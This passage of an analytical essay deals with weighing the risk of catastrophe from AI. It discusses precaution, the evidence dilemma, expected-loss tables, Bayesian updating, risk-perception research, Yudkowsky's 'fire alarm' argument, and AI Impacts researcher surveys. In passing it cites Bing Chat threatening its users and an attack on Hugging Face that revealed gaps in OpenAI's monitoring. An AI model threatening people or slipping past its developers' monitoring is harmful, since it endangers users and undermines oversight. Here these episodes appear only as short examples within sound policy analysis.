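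Many institutions already treat the two kinds of error differently. Price quotes the philosopher Heather Douglas, who points out that emergency rooms accept many false alarms to avoid missing a heart attack, while criminal courts let some guilty people go to avoid convicting the innocent.

Price uses the space shuttle Challenger as an example of what can happen when people ignore a warning. It exploded after launch on 28 January 1986, killing its crew of seven. Cold weather had affected the O-rings, rubber-like seals in the booster rockets. Roger Boisjoly, an engineer at Thiokol, the company that supplied them, had warned managers about the seals six months earlier. The day before the launch, with below-freezing temperatures forecast, he and his colleagues argued for hours that launching was too dangerous. Thiokol's managers agreed at first and recommended a delay. After NASA officials objected,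 one of them asking whether Thiokol wanted him to wait until April, the managers overruled their engineers.

NASA's management said it aimed for a risk of catastrophic failure of 1 in 100,000. The physicist Richard Feynman, who served on the commission that investigated the Challenger accident, found that the agency's engineers put the risk at about 1 in 100. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) notes that Challenger had already flown nine successful missions, which made it easier to neglect the warnings. Those missions were very weak evidence of safety, because a clean record was likely on either estimate. If the engineers' figure was right, the chance of nine successes in a row was 0.99⁹, or about 91%.

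Price acknowledges that AI differs from the shuttle. Boisjoly's team had designed the part they expected to fail, whereas nobody has yet designed the AI systems that people fear most, and leading AI researchers disagree about the danger. Also, NASA could have waited for warmer weather, while a long delay to AI might do a lot of harm, including by holding back medical advances that would have saved lives.

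If the danger of AI is unsettled, it is hard to say what level of risk is acceptable. Price suggests commercial aviation as a crude guide. With roughly 100,000 flights a day and about three serious accidents a year, the risk is about one in 10 million per flight, and he thinks we should accept no higher risk from species-threatening AI. But the risk people accept depends on the alternative. A patient may agree to an operation with a 1% chance of death if the disease is more likely to kill them. Cowen thinks of AI more like the operation, because he believes doing without it is dangerous too.

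The best-known objection to Price's principle is *Pascal's mugging*, a thought experiment in which a stranger persuades the philosopher Blaise Pascal to hand over his wallet by promising an astronomically large reward. If the reward is large enough, even a tiny probability of receiving it seems to justify handing over the wallet. By the same reasoning, anyone could block any project by claiming that it might destroy the world. Price accepts that this worry is reasonable and says people have to rely on experts to separate serious warnings from silly ones. But he thinks the objection doesn't apply to AI at present, because the probabilities researchers give are far from tiny.

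That reply works only if those probabilities are somewhat reliable, which Narayanan and Kapoor deny. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, they warn that with billions of lives at stake, even a 1% estimate could appear to justify drastic measures such as stopping AI development. They therefore place the burden of proof on anyone who wants to restrict people's freedom, while Price places it on anyone who wants to dismiss the danger. The two rules are compatible as long as taking a warning seriously means research and monitoring, which restrict people very little, but they conflict if the only effective precaution is to stop people from building something.

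### The evidence dilemma

Governments also have to decide when to act. The first International AI Safety Report, published in January 2025, called this problem the "evidence dilemma". *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) quotes its description. If governments act early, on limited evidence, their measures may turn out to be ineffective or unnecessary. If they wait for stronger evidence, a sudden leap in capabilities could leave society unprepared or make it impossible to reduce the risk.

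In the 2026 edition, Bengio and colleagues add that acting too early can entrench measures that do not work. One of their examples is rules that apply only to models trained with more than a certain amount of computing power. Developers have since learned to improve models by letting them use more computing power when they answer a question, so a model can become more capable without crossing the threshold.

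Bengio and colleagues give several reasons why evidence comes slowly. Researchers cannot reliably explain why a model produces a particular output. Companies know about safety problems they do not disclose, and they use more capable systems internally than the ones they sell. Major laws typically take years to pass, while the best models improve noticeably month to month.

Casper and colleagues argue that part of the dilemma disappears if governments distinguish two kinds of regulation. *Substantive* rules limit what developers may do with their systems, and *process* rules govern how they do it. In the food industry, banning an ingredient is a substantive rule and requiring nutrition labels is a process rule. Poor evidence can justify postponing a ban, but it is a reason to introduce process rules sooner, because they produce the missing evidence. The paper lists 15 goals for process rules,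 including registering the most advanced models with the government, having outsiders assess their risks, reporting incidents and protecting whistleblowers.

Without such rules, companies decide what everyone else finds out. In February 2023 Microsoft's Bing Chat threatened some of its users, and Casper and colleagues complain that the company never published a report on what went wrong. OpenAI was more open about the attack on Hugging Face, but it still limited what outsiders could investigate.

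Casper and colleagues also recall that tobacco and fossil fuel companies used demands for more evidence to delay regulation. S. J. Green, a former head of research at British American Tobacco, later called the demand for scientific proof "a formula for inaction and delay". This history is a good reason to check who is asking for more evidence. It is less useful for deciding whether the evidence on AI is sufficient, because the warnings about tobacco and fossil fuels turned out to be right, and a fair test would also include false alarms.

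In September 2024, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed SB 1047, a bill that would have imposed safety requirements on developers of the most advanced models. He said that policy had to rest on empirical evidence, and that month he asked for the study that became the California report. In it, Bommasani and colleagues concluded that evidence need not mean harm that has already happened. They recommended that governments require more transparency, collect reports of harm and have outsiders check companies' safety claims.

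People can sometimes foresee a harm before it happens. For example, nobody needs to see a nuclear weapon explode to predict that it would do enormous damage. But that prediction comes from well-tested physics, and there is no comparable theory of how superhuman AI would behave, so the example doesn't show that people can foresee harm from superhuman AI.

Casper and colleagues consider the cost of process rules to companies small compared with the risks, and say that the largest developers have already promised to do much of what the rules would require. But these rules have limits too. Reports protect people only if someone acts on them, and incident reports are most useful if small failures come before large ones. They would come too late if the first serious loss of control could not be reversed.

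### Rules for risks that nobody can quantify

Tokson, a law professor, argues in *Uncertainty, Catastrophic Risk, and AI Regulation* (2024) that uncertainty about AI's danger does not by itself rule out regulation. Governments often regulate without precise probabilities, and he gives the examples of climate change, pandemics and genetic modification. He was replying to Narayanan and Kapoor, particularly to their principle that the state should not limit freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. He argues that this principle, taken seriously, would invalidate a large share of existing law. He concedes that the uncertainty about AI is greater than in his other examples, and that regulation could still be a mistake if it sacrificed benefits larger than the harms it prevented.

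Tokson goes further and recommends *maximin*, which means choosing the policy whose worst outcome is least bad. Maximin needs no probabilities, so it is attractive when nobody can agree on them. But ignoring probabilities also makes it vulnerable to Pascal's mugging, because a far-fetched disaster counts as much as a likely one. Tokson avoids this by applying maximin only where the risk of catastrophe is "nontrivial". People can still disagree about whether a risk is nontrivial, though probably less than they would about its exact probability. A rough judgement may be enough to settle the question, even when a precise figure is out of reach.

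Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to adopt policies that make sense across a range of estimates of the danger and that help on balance even if the danger is negligible. Better protection against hacking would be an obvious candidate, since it is useful against ordinary criminals as well as rogue AI. They reject restrictions on AI development, which they expect to increase the existential risk, but they leave the argument for that claim to a later essay.

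In a comment on the essay at AI Snake Oil, the newsletter that published it, Aryeh Englander asked how, if nobody can estimate the danger, Narayanan and Kapoor can be confident that restrictions would increase it. Englander also suggested that policies should help whether the risk is high or negligible.

One possible answer to the first question is that people can know an action increases a risk without knowing how large the risk is, as with removing the battery from a smoke alarm. Narayanan and Kapoor would have to show that restrictions on AI likewise increase risk, for example by driving development to less careful places. Englander's second question is harder to answer. A rule that accepts only measures that help even if there is no danger would exclude fire insurance, which is a waste of money for anyone whose house never burns down. It would also exclude any precaution against AI that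 is worth taking only if the danger is real.

### Where the choice flips

A decision table shows when the probability of a catastrophe matters. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a catastrophe would be a loss of 1,000 units, and that slowing AI development would lose 20 units in delayed benefits but halve the probability of a catastrophe. The table's entries are average losses, so lower is better.

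| | AI would be catastrophic at full speed | AI would be safe at full speed |
|---|---|---|
| Carry on at full speed | 1,000 | 0 |
| Slow down | 520 | 20 |

If *p* is the probability that AI would be catastrophic at full speed, the expected loss is 1,000*p* for carrying on and 20 + 500*p* for slowing down. The two are equal when *p* is 4%. At 1%, carrying on is better, with an expected loss of 10 against 25. At 10%, slowing down is better, with 70 against 100.

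The threshold depends on how well the precaution works. If *r* is the share of catastrophes it prevents, it pays when

*p* > *C* / (*r* × *L*).

Other invented precautions against the same loss have very different thresholds:

| Precaution | Cost | Share of catastrophes prevented | Worth taking if *p* is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow down, and rivals do the same | 20 | 50% | 4% |
| Slow down, but most rivals do not | 20 | 10% | 20% |
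| Slow down, and a reckless rival takes the lead | 20 | Less than none: the danger rises | Never worth taking |
| Require incident reports | 0.1 | 5% | 0.2% |
| Improve computer security, which saves more than it costs | −1 | 1% | Always worth taking |

If the superforecasters and AI experts in the persuasion tournament used their medians of 0.38% and 3% as *p*, both groups would require incident reports and neither would slow down. Alexander, at 33%, would do both, even if most rivals did not slow down. But if Cowen is right that the main effect of waiting is to let a more dangerous rival take the lead, slowing down is a mistake at any probability, and Alexander's 33% would be an even stronger reason not to do it. It would then be more useful to argue about what the rival would do than about *p*.

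Only the last precaution in the table clearly passes Narayanan and Kapoor's test. Requiring incident reports would cost a little and be useless if there were no danger, so it fails the test unless the reports bring some other benefit. Yet the requirement would be worthwhile on any estimate of the danger above 0.2%.

For the first table, maximin favours different options depending on whether it is applied to the table's entries or to single outcomes. Slowing down has the better worst entry, 520 against 1,000, and maximin would favour it even if *p* were one in a billion. But 520 is an average. The total loss is 1,020 when slowing down fails to prevent the catastrophe, so maximin favours carrying on when applied to single outcomes. It clearly favours a precaution only if the precaution removes the worst outcome altogether, and hardly anyone claims that regulating AI would do that.

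The table can also be used to estimate the value of further research. Suppose that *p* is 3%, so that carrying on has an expected loss of 30, slightly better than the 35 for slowing down. If a perfect study could reveal whether AI would be catastrophic, people would slow down only if it was, and the expected loss would fall to 3% of 520, or 15.6. The study would be worth up to 14.4 units, almost three-quarters of the 20 units lost through slowing down itself. Real studies are worth less because they leave doubt, and one that finished too late for slowing down to help would be worth nothing for this decision.

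## How a sudden advance should change a judgement, and why it may change it differently

Some evidence about AI comes from planned studies, but much of it comes from companies releasing systems that can do more than people expected. Probability theory provides a standard for how much such an advance should change a person's estimate of the long-run danger. Psychologists who study risk have found several reasons why people may change their estimates by more or less than this.

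### Bayes' rule in odds form

Bayes' rule, which evaluators can use to interpret a model's test results, is easier to apply to news about AI when a person states probabilities as odds. A probability *p* corresponds to odds of *p* / (1 − *p*), so 10% is 1 to 9 and 50% is 1 to 1. When an event *E* occurs, the odds of a claim change as follows:

odds after *E* = odds before *E* × P(*E* if the claim is true) / P(*E* if the claim is false).

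The last fraction is the *likelihood ratio*. Suppose someone puts the long-run danger at 10% and sees an event that they consider twice as likely if AI will be catastrophic as if it won't. The ratio is 2, so their odds rise from 1:9 to 2:9, a probability of about 18%.

The ratio depends on how much better one hypothesis predicts the event than the other does, so even an astonishing event can leave an estimate unchanged. Someone might have thought a machine proof of the Riemann hypothesis in 2026 almost impossible, and equally so whether or not AI will be catastrophic. For that person, the proof is evidence that highly capable AI will come sooner, which affects the danger only indirectly.

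### Sooner is not the same as more dangerous

Suppose someone thinks there is a 50% chance that highly capable AI will arrive by 2050, and a 10% risk if it does. For them, the danger from AI built by then is 5%. An advance then occurs that they consider four times as likely if highly capable AI is coming by 2050 as if it is not. Their odds of arrival rise from 1:1 to 4:1, a probability of 80%. If the conditional risk stays at 10%, the danger from AI built by 2050 rises from 5% to 8%.

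The same person might already be 95% sure that highly capable AI will come eventually. Evidence of the same strength raises those odds from 19 to 1 to 76 to 1, or about 99%, and the total danger rises from 9.5% to 9.9%. After the same advance, a survey that asked this person about 2050 would record a large increase in worry, while one that asked about the long run would record almost none.

The conditional risk may not stay at 10%, however, because an earlier arrival leaves researchers less time to work on alignment. Suppose the person thinks the risk is 15% if highly capable AI comes by 2050 and 5% if it comes later. The last two columns of the table compare this view with the simpler one.

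| | AI comes by 2050 | AI comes later | AI never comes | Total danger if the risk is always 10% | Total danger if the risk is 15% early and 5% late |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the advance | 50% | 45% | 5% | 9.5% | 9.75% |
| After the advance | 80% | 19% | 1% | 9.9% | 12.95% |

In the last column the total rises by a third, even though the person thinks early and late AI are each as dangerous as before. But if the advance frightened governments into taking precautions that cut the risk of early AI from 15% to 10%, the total would fall to 8.95%, lower than before the advance. A person could therefore become less worried after a dramatic breakthrough without being confused.

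### Why an expected advance should move nobody on average

An advance should change a person's judgement only to the extent that they did not expect it. Superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance that AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, according to *When is this worrisome sort of AI going to be developed?*, a page on the website for a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. AI systems reached that standard in July 2025. Anyone who had shared the forecast had good reason to revise their timeline, but someone who had been sure of the result had none.

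Most cases lie in between. Suppose a person puts the danger at 10% and sees an 80% chance of an advance that would raise the figure to 12%. If the advance does not come, the estimate must fall to a value *x* that keeps the average where it started:

0.8 × 12% + 0.2 × *x* = 10%, so *x* = 2%.

A person who would stay at 10% without the advance is inconsistent. The average of their two possible future estimates is 11.6%, so that should already be their estimate.

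People can still predict which way their opinion will probably move, as Carlsmith explained in an essay of May 2023, written after the release of GPT-4 had made many people more worried. The person in the example can be 80% sure of becoming more worried. But they cannot expect to become more worried on average, because the small likely rise and the large unlikely fall cancel out.

Carlsmith illustrates this with a story he credits to the researcher Katja Grace. You are in a boat, and you think there is an 80% chance of a waterfall two miles ahead. If there is one, it has a 10% chance of being big enough to kill you, so your risk of death is 8%. A mile downstream there will be a sign if the river has no waterfall. You will probably see no sign, and your estimate of the risk will then rise to 10%, although you will still expect to survive. Similarly, someone who thinks that highly capable AI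 is likely to come and will probably be safe should expect to worry more as it approaches, and less once they are past it.

Such a person can expect only a limited increase. If they jump to 50% when no sign appears, they must have learned something about the size of the waterfall, or they did not really believe their earlier 10%. In general, nobody should think there is more than a 1 in *x* chance that their estimate will ever grow *x*-fold, since otherwise the average of their future estimates would exceed the present one. Carlsmith applies this to the philosopher David Thorstad, who had put the danger at one in five million. Anyone with that estimate should think there is at most a 1 in 10,000 chance that evidence will ever raise it above 0.2%. (Thorstad later called the figure too generous and doubted that such estimates make sense.) The same limit applies to pessimists, so a person who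 is 99.99% sure of catastrophe should think there is at most a 1% chance that their estimate will ever fall to 99%.

These limits are useful for judging real changes of mind, but they rarely show that anyone reasoned badly. If each of five independent advances had an 80% chance of causing a small rise, all five would cause one about a third of the time, so steadily growing worry is weak evidence of a mistake. Three doublings in a row are more suspicious, since a consistent person should have given them a chance of at most one in eight. But unlikely things do happen, and when a thousand survey respondents have all seen the same release, their surprises are not independent. Carlsmith also warns against keeping an old number for the sake of consistency. A person who finds that last year's estimate was foolish should admit it.

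### Knowing something and feeling it

Carlsmith thinks many people break these rules because they expect an advance intellectually but do not feel it until they see it. In his example, somebody is 80% sure that GPT-6, then a hypothetical future model, will be "scary smart". Face to face with such a model they would put the danger at 50%, and otherwise at 10%. Their estimate today should be

0.8 × 50% + 0.2 × 10% = 42%.

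But the frightening model is years away, so they imagine that it would raise their estimate only to 20%, and they arrive at 18% overall. Carlsmith illustrates the inconsistency with a bet. Today this person would agree to sell a ticket that pays $100 in a catastrophe for $30 if GPT-6 turns out to be scary, because they think the ticket would then be worth only $20. If GPT-6 does turn out to be scary, they will value the ticket at $50 but have to sell it for $30.

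Carlsmith admits to a similar mistake. The estimates in his 2021 report implied a conditional risk of only about 8%, but he later realised he would be more frightened than that if he actually faced machines better than people at science, strategy and persuasion.

A person's future fear is not always a good guide. Somebody with a phobia of flying knows that once on board they will think a crash much more likely, but they should ignore this when booking the ticket, because they will learn nothing about how often aircraft crash by sitting in one. Carlsmith generally trusts his future self about AI because that self will have seen more. This is reasonable as far as the new system is informative. A user does learn something about what AI can do from an hour with a new model, but much less about whether people will be able to control its successors.

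People's gut reactions can also be too weak. Carlsmith notes that people who once imagined they would be alarmed by machines that could plan or hold a conversation may not be when such machines arrive, because the world still feels ordinary and they still have everyday problems such as back pain.

### Dread, signals and memory

Psychologists had studied such reactions to nuclear power, chemicals and other hazards long before chatbots existed. They typically asked people to rate dozens of activities and technologies on qualities such as whether the risk is voluntary and whether science understands it. Paul Slovic reviewed this work in *Perception of risk* (1987) and described two main dimensions. *Dread* is high when a hazard seems uncontrollable, fatal and able to kill many people at once. *Unfamiliarity*, which Slovic called unknown risk, is high when a hazard is new, hard to observe and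 slow to show its effects. Nuclear power scored high on both. Laypeople's ratings of risk depend strongly on dread, while experts' ratings follow the expected number of deaths more closely.

Dread can be rational, since it may partly reflect how large people think the loss would be. But people make a mistake when they let dread raise their estimate of how likely the loss is.

Slovic also used the idea of *signal value*, what an event suggests about the future. *The Social Amplification of Risk* (Kasperson, Renn and colleagues, 1988) explains it by comparing two accidents. A train wreck may kill many people without disturbing the public, because everyone understands trains. A small accident at a nuclear reactor can cause great alarm if people conclude that nobody has the technology under control and that worse will follow. This reasoning resembles Bayes' rule, since a minor failure can be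 good evidence that the people in charge are incompetent. The attack on Hugging Face did limited damage but gave evidence about OpenAI's monitoring.

In 1973, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman gave the name *availability* to people's habit of judging how likely something is by how easily examples come to mind. Kasperson and colleagues note that dramatic accidents make a hazard easier to remember and imagine, and that people's estimates of the main causes of death are related to how much the media cover each one. Personal experience can reassure people, as driving does for most because their trips usually end safely, or alarm them, as living through a tornado or a flood does.

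Kasperson and colleagues wanted to combine these findings with what sociologists knew about institutions and the media. They asked why hazards that experts consider minor sometimes cause a huge public reaction. They compare society to a stereo receiver, which can strengthen or weaken a signal. Scientists, journalists, activists, public agencies and groups of friends all select and reinterpret information about a hazard as they pass it on. People's responses to that information then have consequences of their own. The accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979 was unlikely to kill anyone, but it led to stricter regulation and more opposition to nuclear power around the world. After Switzerland destroyed 200 tons of contaminated Vacherin cheese, worldwide sales of the cheese fell by more than 25%. French producers, who had at first welcomed their rivals' trouble, lost sales too.

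Four features of information can amplify a risk: how much information there is, how disputed it is, how dramatic it is, and what images it calls up. Heavy coverage can raise fear even if it is accurate and balanced, because reassurance does not easily undo a frightening message. Society can also play down a hazard. Kasperson and colleagues cite smoking, indoor radon and driving without a seat belt as well-documented dangers that the public took too calmly.

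None of this research concerned chatbots, but each idea suggests how people might react to one that millions can try.

| Idea | What it predicts for such a chatbot |
|---|---|
| Unfamiliarity | Using it makes AI less strange, so users become calmer than people who have only heard about it. |
| Dread | People fear the chatbot itself very little, since using it is voluntary and it kills nobody. They fear it much more if they see it as an early form of something uncontrollable. |
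| Signal value | A harmless release still causes alarm if people conclude that AI is advancing faster than its makers understand it. A small failure, such as Bing Chat's threats to its users, causes more. |
| Availability | Hundreds of ordinary conversations come to mind before any catastrophe does, so the danger seems remote until a vivid incident or heavy press coverage changes what people remember. |
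| Social amplification | Worry follows the amount of coverage and the disputes among experts more closely than it follows what the system can do, and one company's failure damages trust in the others. |

The predictions conflict, so almost any result could seem to confirm one of them. Kasperson and colleagues called their work a "fledgling conceptual framework" and left open whether it would ever predict specific reactions. The framework is most useful where it predicts a difference between groups. If familiarity matters most, for example, heavy users of ChatGPT should worry less than people who only read about it. But this comparison is flawed, because people who already distrust AI may avoid using it.

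Their paper also denies that a "true" risk exists apart from society's experience of it. That view makes sense for effects such as lost sales and trust, which depend on what people believe. It is much less convincing for extinction, which would be just as complete if nobody had expected it.

A strong public reaction to ChatGPT is consistent with good reasoning. Under Bayes' rule, someone whose last conversation with a machine was with a telephone menu could justifiably change their judgement much more than researchers who already knew similar models. To tell a sound reaction from an excessive one, a study would have to measure what people expected beforehand, and whether they changed their minds about when AI will come or about how dangerous it will be.

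### A fire alarm for AI

If people judge a danger partly by watching one another, whether an advance makes it socially acceptable to worry may matter more than what it shows about AI. Yudkowsky, an early and prominent writer on the danger of superintelligence, argued in *There's no fire alarm for artificial general intelligence* (2017) that no advance short of AGI would make worrying acceptable in this way.

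Yudkowsky started from a 1968 experiment by psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley, in which students filled in a questionnaire while smoke entered the room. Students sitting alone responded 75% of the time. When two actors in the room pretended not to care, only 10% did. Of eight groups of three real students, five did nothing, even when the smoke made them cough. In Yudkowsky's explanation, nobody wants to look panicky, so each person stays calm while checking how the others react, and everyone sees only calm faces. A fire alarm creates *common knowledge*, meaning that everyone knows about it and knows that everyone else does too. It is weaker evidence of fire than smoke under a door, since most alarms are false, but it makes leaving the building socially safe.

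Yudkowsky expected many signs that AGI was approaching, but none that would serve as a general alarm. One reason is that experts often cannot tell how close a technology is. In 1939 the physicist Enrico Fermi was 90% confident that a chain reaction in uranium was impossible, three years before he oversaw the first one. Another reason is that each achievement is ambiguous. Machines tend to master first the impressive tasks whose difficulty people had most overestimated, so observers learned more about chess than about progress in AI when the computer Deep Blue beat the world chess champion in 1997. In terms of Bayes' rule, the likelihood ratio was close to 1. Yudkowsky thought the program AlphaGo's success at Go was more informative because its methods were more general, but he acknowledged that anyone could dispute this.

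He also doubted that confident sceptics based their predictions on a model of progress. When most members of a conference panel agreed that AGI was far off, he asked the panel to name the least impressive thing they were very confident AI could not do within two years. After a silence, two of them offered tentative answers. Their hesitation shows how hard short-range forecasting is, though this difficulty counts equally against anyone who is sure that AGI is near.

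Yudkowsky concluded that people waiting for a clear signal would wait until it was too late. As a test, he suggested imagining that everyone on Earth agreed on the probability of AGI within some number of years and on what to do about it. If acting would then feel much easier, fear of looking foolish is holding the person back, and more evidence about AI will not remove that fear.

In *Beyond fire alarms*, Grace (2021) agreed that embarrassment makes people less cautious than they should be, but thought Yudkowsky was wrong about fire alarms. In a filmed rerun of the smoke experiment, the person surrounded by unconcerned actors stayed in the room even though an alarm was ringing. In another filmed test, people who heard an alarm waited to be told what to do. Grace thinks that real alarms help mainly by waking people who are asleep, by carrying the authority of a school or an employer, and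 by giving nervous people something to point to besides their own nerves. All of these can work by degrees. A researcher who is worried about AI can cite a survey of experts or an impressive new model, and each makes it slightly easier for the next person to speak up.

Grace also looked for alarms in the history of other dangers and found few. Worry about the ozone layer, climate change and genetic engineering grew step by step, as a few people risked embarrassment and others investigated. Hiroshima came closest to being an exception, but even that did not make it obvious what everyone should do next. Her advice therefore differs. She thinks someone who finds the evidence too weak to justify acting should not act merely because no alarm will ever sound, but should keep weighing the evidence and correct for the pressure to seem relaxed. Since people build fire alarms, they could also build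 one for AI by agreeing in advance on what should trigger a response.

Later events support parts of both arguments. After ChatGPT and GPT-4, some readers of Yudkowsky's essay decided that the alarm had gone off after all. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned over safety, and talk of extinction spread far beyond the industry. Lambert (2026), in *One resignation turned the embers of AI fear into a wildfire*, argues that earlier warnings had not caught on in this way, and that the attack on Hugging Face and the Navier–Stokes result had since made people more receptive. This fits Grace's account of concern that builds up gradually, and Kasperson and colleagues had listed resignations "in conscience" among the events with high signal value. Worry has also become more respectable. Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien (2026), in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, report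 that the book of that name won praise from people as different as Whoopi Goldberg and Steve Bannon. But common knowledge has not followed. The science writer Philip Ball, in *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, describes extinction as a story that the AI industry has imposed on everyone else, and in October Alexander was still arguing with the psychologist Steven Pinker about whether AI is dangerous, in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI* (2026). In November, wennerberg (2026), in *Why don't people take the AI prophets of doom more seriously?*, recalled asking at a book talk why campaigners against data centres and campaigners against extinction had so little to do with each other, and hearing the audience laugh. So far Yudkowsky has been right that no advance would end the argument, but he was less right about what a public panic would look like. He expected one to arise by coincidence,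 perhaps because of a Hollywood film, and to centre on fairly trivial dangers, but this one followed real incidents and was about extinction.

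## Surveys of experts and forecasters over time

To measure how a sudden advance changed experts' judgement, a survey has to ask them the same questions before and after it. AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, California, happened to do this with ChatGPT. It surveyed machine-learning researchers in the summer of 2022, a few months before the release, and again in October 2023. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) reports the results of both surveys.

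AI Impacts wrote to researchers who had recently published at leading AI venues. These were the NeurIPS and ICML conferences in 2022, and AI Impacts added four more venues in 2023.

| | June–August 2022 | October 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Venues | 2 | 6 |
| Respondents | 738 | 2,778 |
| Response rate | About 17% | 15% |
| Year by which high-level machine intelligence has a 50% chance of being possible | 2060 | 2047 |
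| Year by which it has a 10% chance | 2029 | 2027 |
| Median probability of an extremely bad long-run outcome | 5% | 5% |
| Mean probability of such an outcome | 14% | 9% |
| Respondents who gave it at least 10% | 48% | 38% |

High-level machine intelligence is achieved when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Respondents estimated when this would be feasible, even if no one used it, assuming that no major disruption would hold science back.

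### Thirteen years in fourteen months

The expected date of high-level machine intelligence moved 13 years closer between the two surveys. It had moved by only one year between 2016, when AI Impacts first ran the survey, and 2022, even though GPT-3 came out in that period. AI Impacts originally published the 2022 date as 2059, but small changes to the code and data cleaning changed it to 2060, according to the preprint of the same study (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024).

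The change is too large to be chance, but nobody can attribute it to ChatGPT alone. In the same 14 months, OpenAI released GPT-4, Google and Anthropic released rival chatbots, two open letters about the dangers of AI received wide publicity, and governments made their first serious moves to regulate AI.

Forecasts for narrower abilities changed much less. Both surveys asked about 32 specific tasks, such as folding laundry or writing a hit song. The expected dates moved only one year closer on average, and for 11 tasks they moved further away. Researchers already expected AI to be able to do most of these tasks within about ten years, so the dates had less room to move. Even so, the 13-year shift seems to reflect a changed impression of where AI was heading more than surprises about particular tasks.

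### Why the median danger stayed at 5%

The median probability researchers gave to an extremely bad outcome was 5% in 2016, 2022 and 2023. These figures partly support the conclusion that researchers came to expect powerful AI much sooner without thinking it any more dangerous, but the wording of the question and the use of a median both need explaining.

Grace and colleagues asked respondents to assume that high-level machine intelligence would exist at some point, and to divide 100% probability among five long-run outcomes for humanity, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". The answers estimate the risk if such AI is built, regardless of when, so respondents could expect it in 2047 instead of 2060 without changing their answers.

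Some respondents also estimated the chance of human extinction, or similarly severe and permanent disempowerment, within the next 100 years. A shorter timeline for AI could raise that estimate, but AI Impacts first asked the question in 2023, so there is no earlier figure to compare it with.

The median also doesn't reflect a change in the answers. In 2022, 48% of respondents gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 10% chance, just short of the majority that would have raised the median to 10%. By 2023 that share had dropped to 38%. The drop is more than four times its standard error, so it is very unlikely to be due to sampling chance. The median still stayed at 5%, because 58% gave at least 5% and people tend to answer in round numbers.

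Respondents were therefore somewhat less worried about the worst outcomes after ChatGPT than before it, but the mean probability they gave to an extremely good outcome also fell slightly. Perhaps some researchers found the new systems easier to control than they had expected, while others were alarmed by the pace, and the two reactions partly cancelled out. This is a guess, because Grace and colleagues did not measure respondents' reasons.

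Other signs of concern had increased before ChatGPT's release. The median probability that researchers gave to an extremely good outcome fell from 20% in 2016 to 10% in 2022 and then stayed there. The share who wanted society to give AI safety research a higher priority rose from 49% to 68% over the same six years, then rose only to 70% in 2023.

### How much the wording matters

A second question in the survey was about when machines would outperform people in every occupation, rather than at every task. In 2023, respondents gave a 50% chance of this by 2116 for occupations and by 2047 for tasks, even though the two questions sound nearly the same. Grace and colleagues do not know why the dates differ. Respondents to the occupations question had first considered particular jobs, such as surgeon and truck driver, which may have made full automation seem harder.

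Forecasts also differ depending on whether respondents are asked for a date or a probability. Half of the respondents gave the years by which high-level machine intelligence would have a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of being feasible, and the 50% point from their answers was 17 years away. The other half gave the chance that it would be feasible within certain numbers of years, usually 10, 20 and 50, and the 50% point from their answers was 34 years away. The published date combines the two groups with equal weight.

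Even that combined date depends on how the researchers calculate it. They fit a curve to each person's three answers and then average the curves. Both steps involve judgement, as Adamczewski (2024) points out in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*

These effects make it hard to take 2047 literally. They matter less for the change since 2022, because AI Impacts used the same wording and method in both years. The date for occupations also moved closer, from 2164 to 2116. For tasks, even the slower of the two 2023 estimates, 34 years, was shorter than the combined 2022 estimate of 37 years.

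The answers about extinction varied less. Each respondent got one of three versions of the question. The median was 5% for extinction or similar disempowerment caused by AI, 5% for the same outcome within 100 years, and 10% for the same outcome caused by people's inability to control AI. The third median is higher than the first, even though losing control is only one of the ways AI could cause extinction. But different people answered each version, and the medians exaggerate the difference between their answers. In 2023, 51% of those asked about loss of control gave a probability of about 10% or more, against 47% of those asked about AI in general. That gap could be due to chance, but it is enough to move the median from 5% to 10%. AI Impacts' *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* gave much the same explanation for the earlier survey.

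In one experiment by the Forecasting Research Institute, people gave far lower estimates of extinction when they answered in the form "1 in X" than when they gave percentages. Katja Grace, who leads the AI Impacts surveys, doubts in the organization's *FAQ* that this explains the 5% estimate. She argues that a researcher who meant one in a million but felt obliged to give a whole percentage would have entered 0% or 1%. Respondents who had thought a lot about the subject also gave similar or slightly higher figures than the rest, which would be odd if 5% were a careless answer. Grace concedes that it is unclear how many respondents had literal extinction in mind, since some mentioned other disasters in their comments.

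### Who answers, and who refuses

AI Impacts invited about 20,000 researchers to take part in its 2023 survey, and about 85% did not. If people who worry about AI are more likely to answer, the 5% is too high. Some researchers may refuse because they reject the premise. The computer scientist Thomas Dietterich declined after reading the questions, according to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*. He thinks the survey's framing promotes the idea that AI threatens humanity's existence.

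AI Impacts answers that its invitation mentioned only "the future of AI progress" and offered payment, which should attract people whatever their opinions. About 95% of those who answered any question reached the end, so few could have quit in protest after starting. The most persuasive evidence is that the median was also 5% among respondents who said they had given little or very little thought to the social effects of smarter-than-human machines, since they are unlikely to have taken part out of worry.

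That is a good reply to the charge that worried researchers dominated the sample, but it does not cover refusals like Dietterich's. AI Impacts estimates, from a tiny informal poll, that about 10% of non-respondents may have stayed away because of their opinions. Suppose that all of these objectors would have put the danger below 5%, and that the other non-respondents think like the people who answered. If *r* is the objectors' share of the non-respondents, the share of all invited researchers who would give at least 5% is

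58% × (1 − 0.85 × *r*).

With *r* at 10% this comes to 53%, so the median stays at 5%. It would fall below 5% if *r* were more than about 16%. In the 2024 survey, AI Impacts gave a link to people who declined so that they could explain why. Only 12 did, and two of them mentioned objections to what such research might lead to. Twelve answers are too few to show whether the true share is above or below 16%.

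So the exact median is uncertain, but even if every non-respondent thought the danger negligible, nearly 1,600 published AI researchers gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance. Grace writes that before these surveys, people often claimed that nobody who worked in AI was worried about it.

### Different people each time

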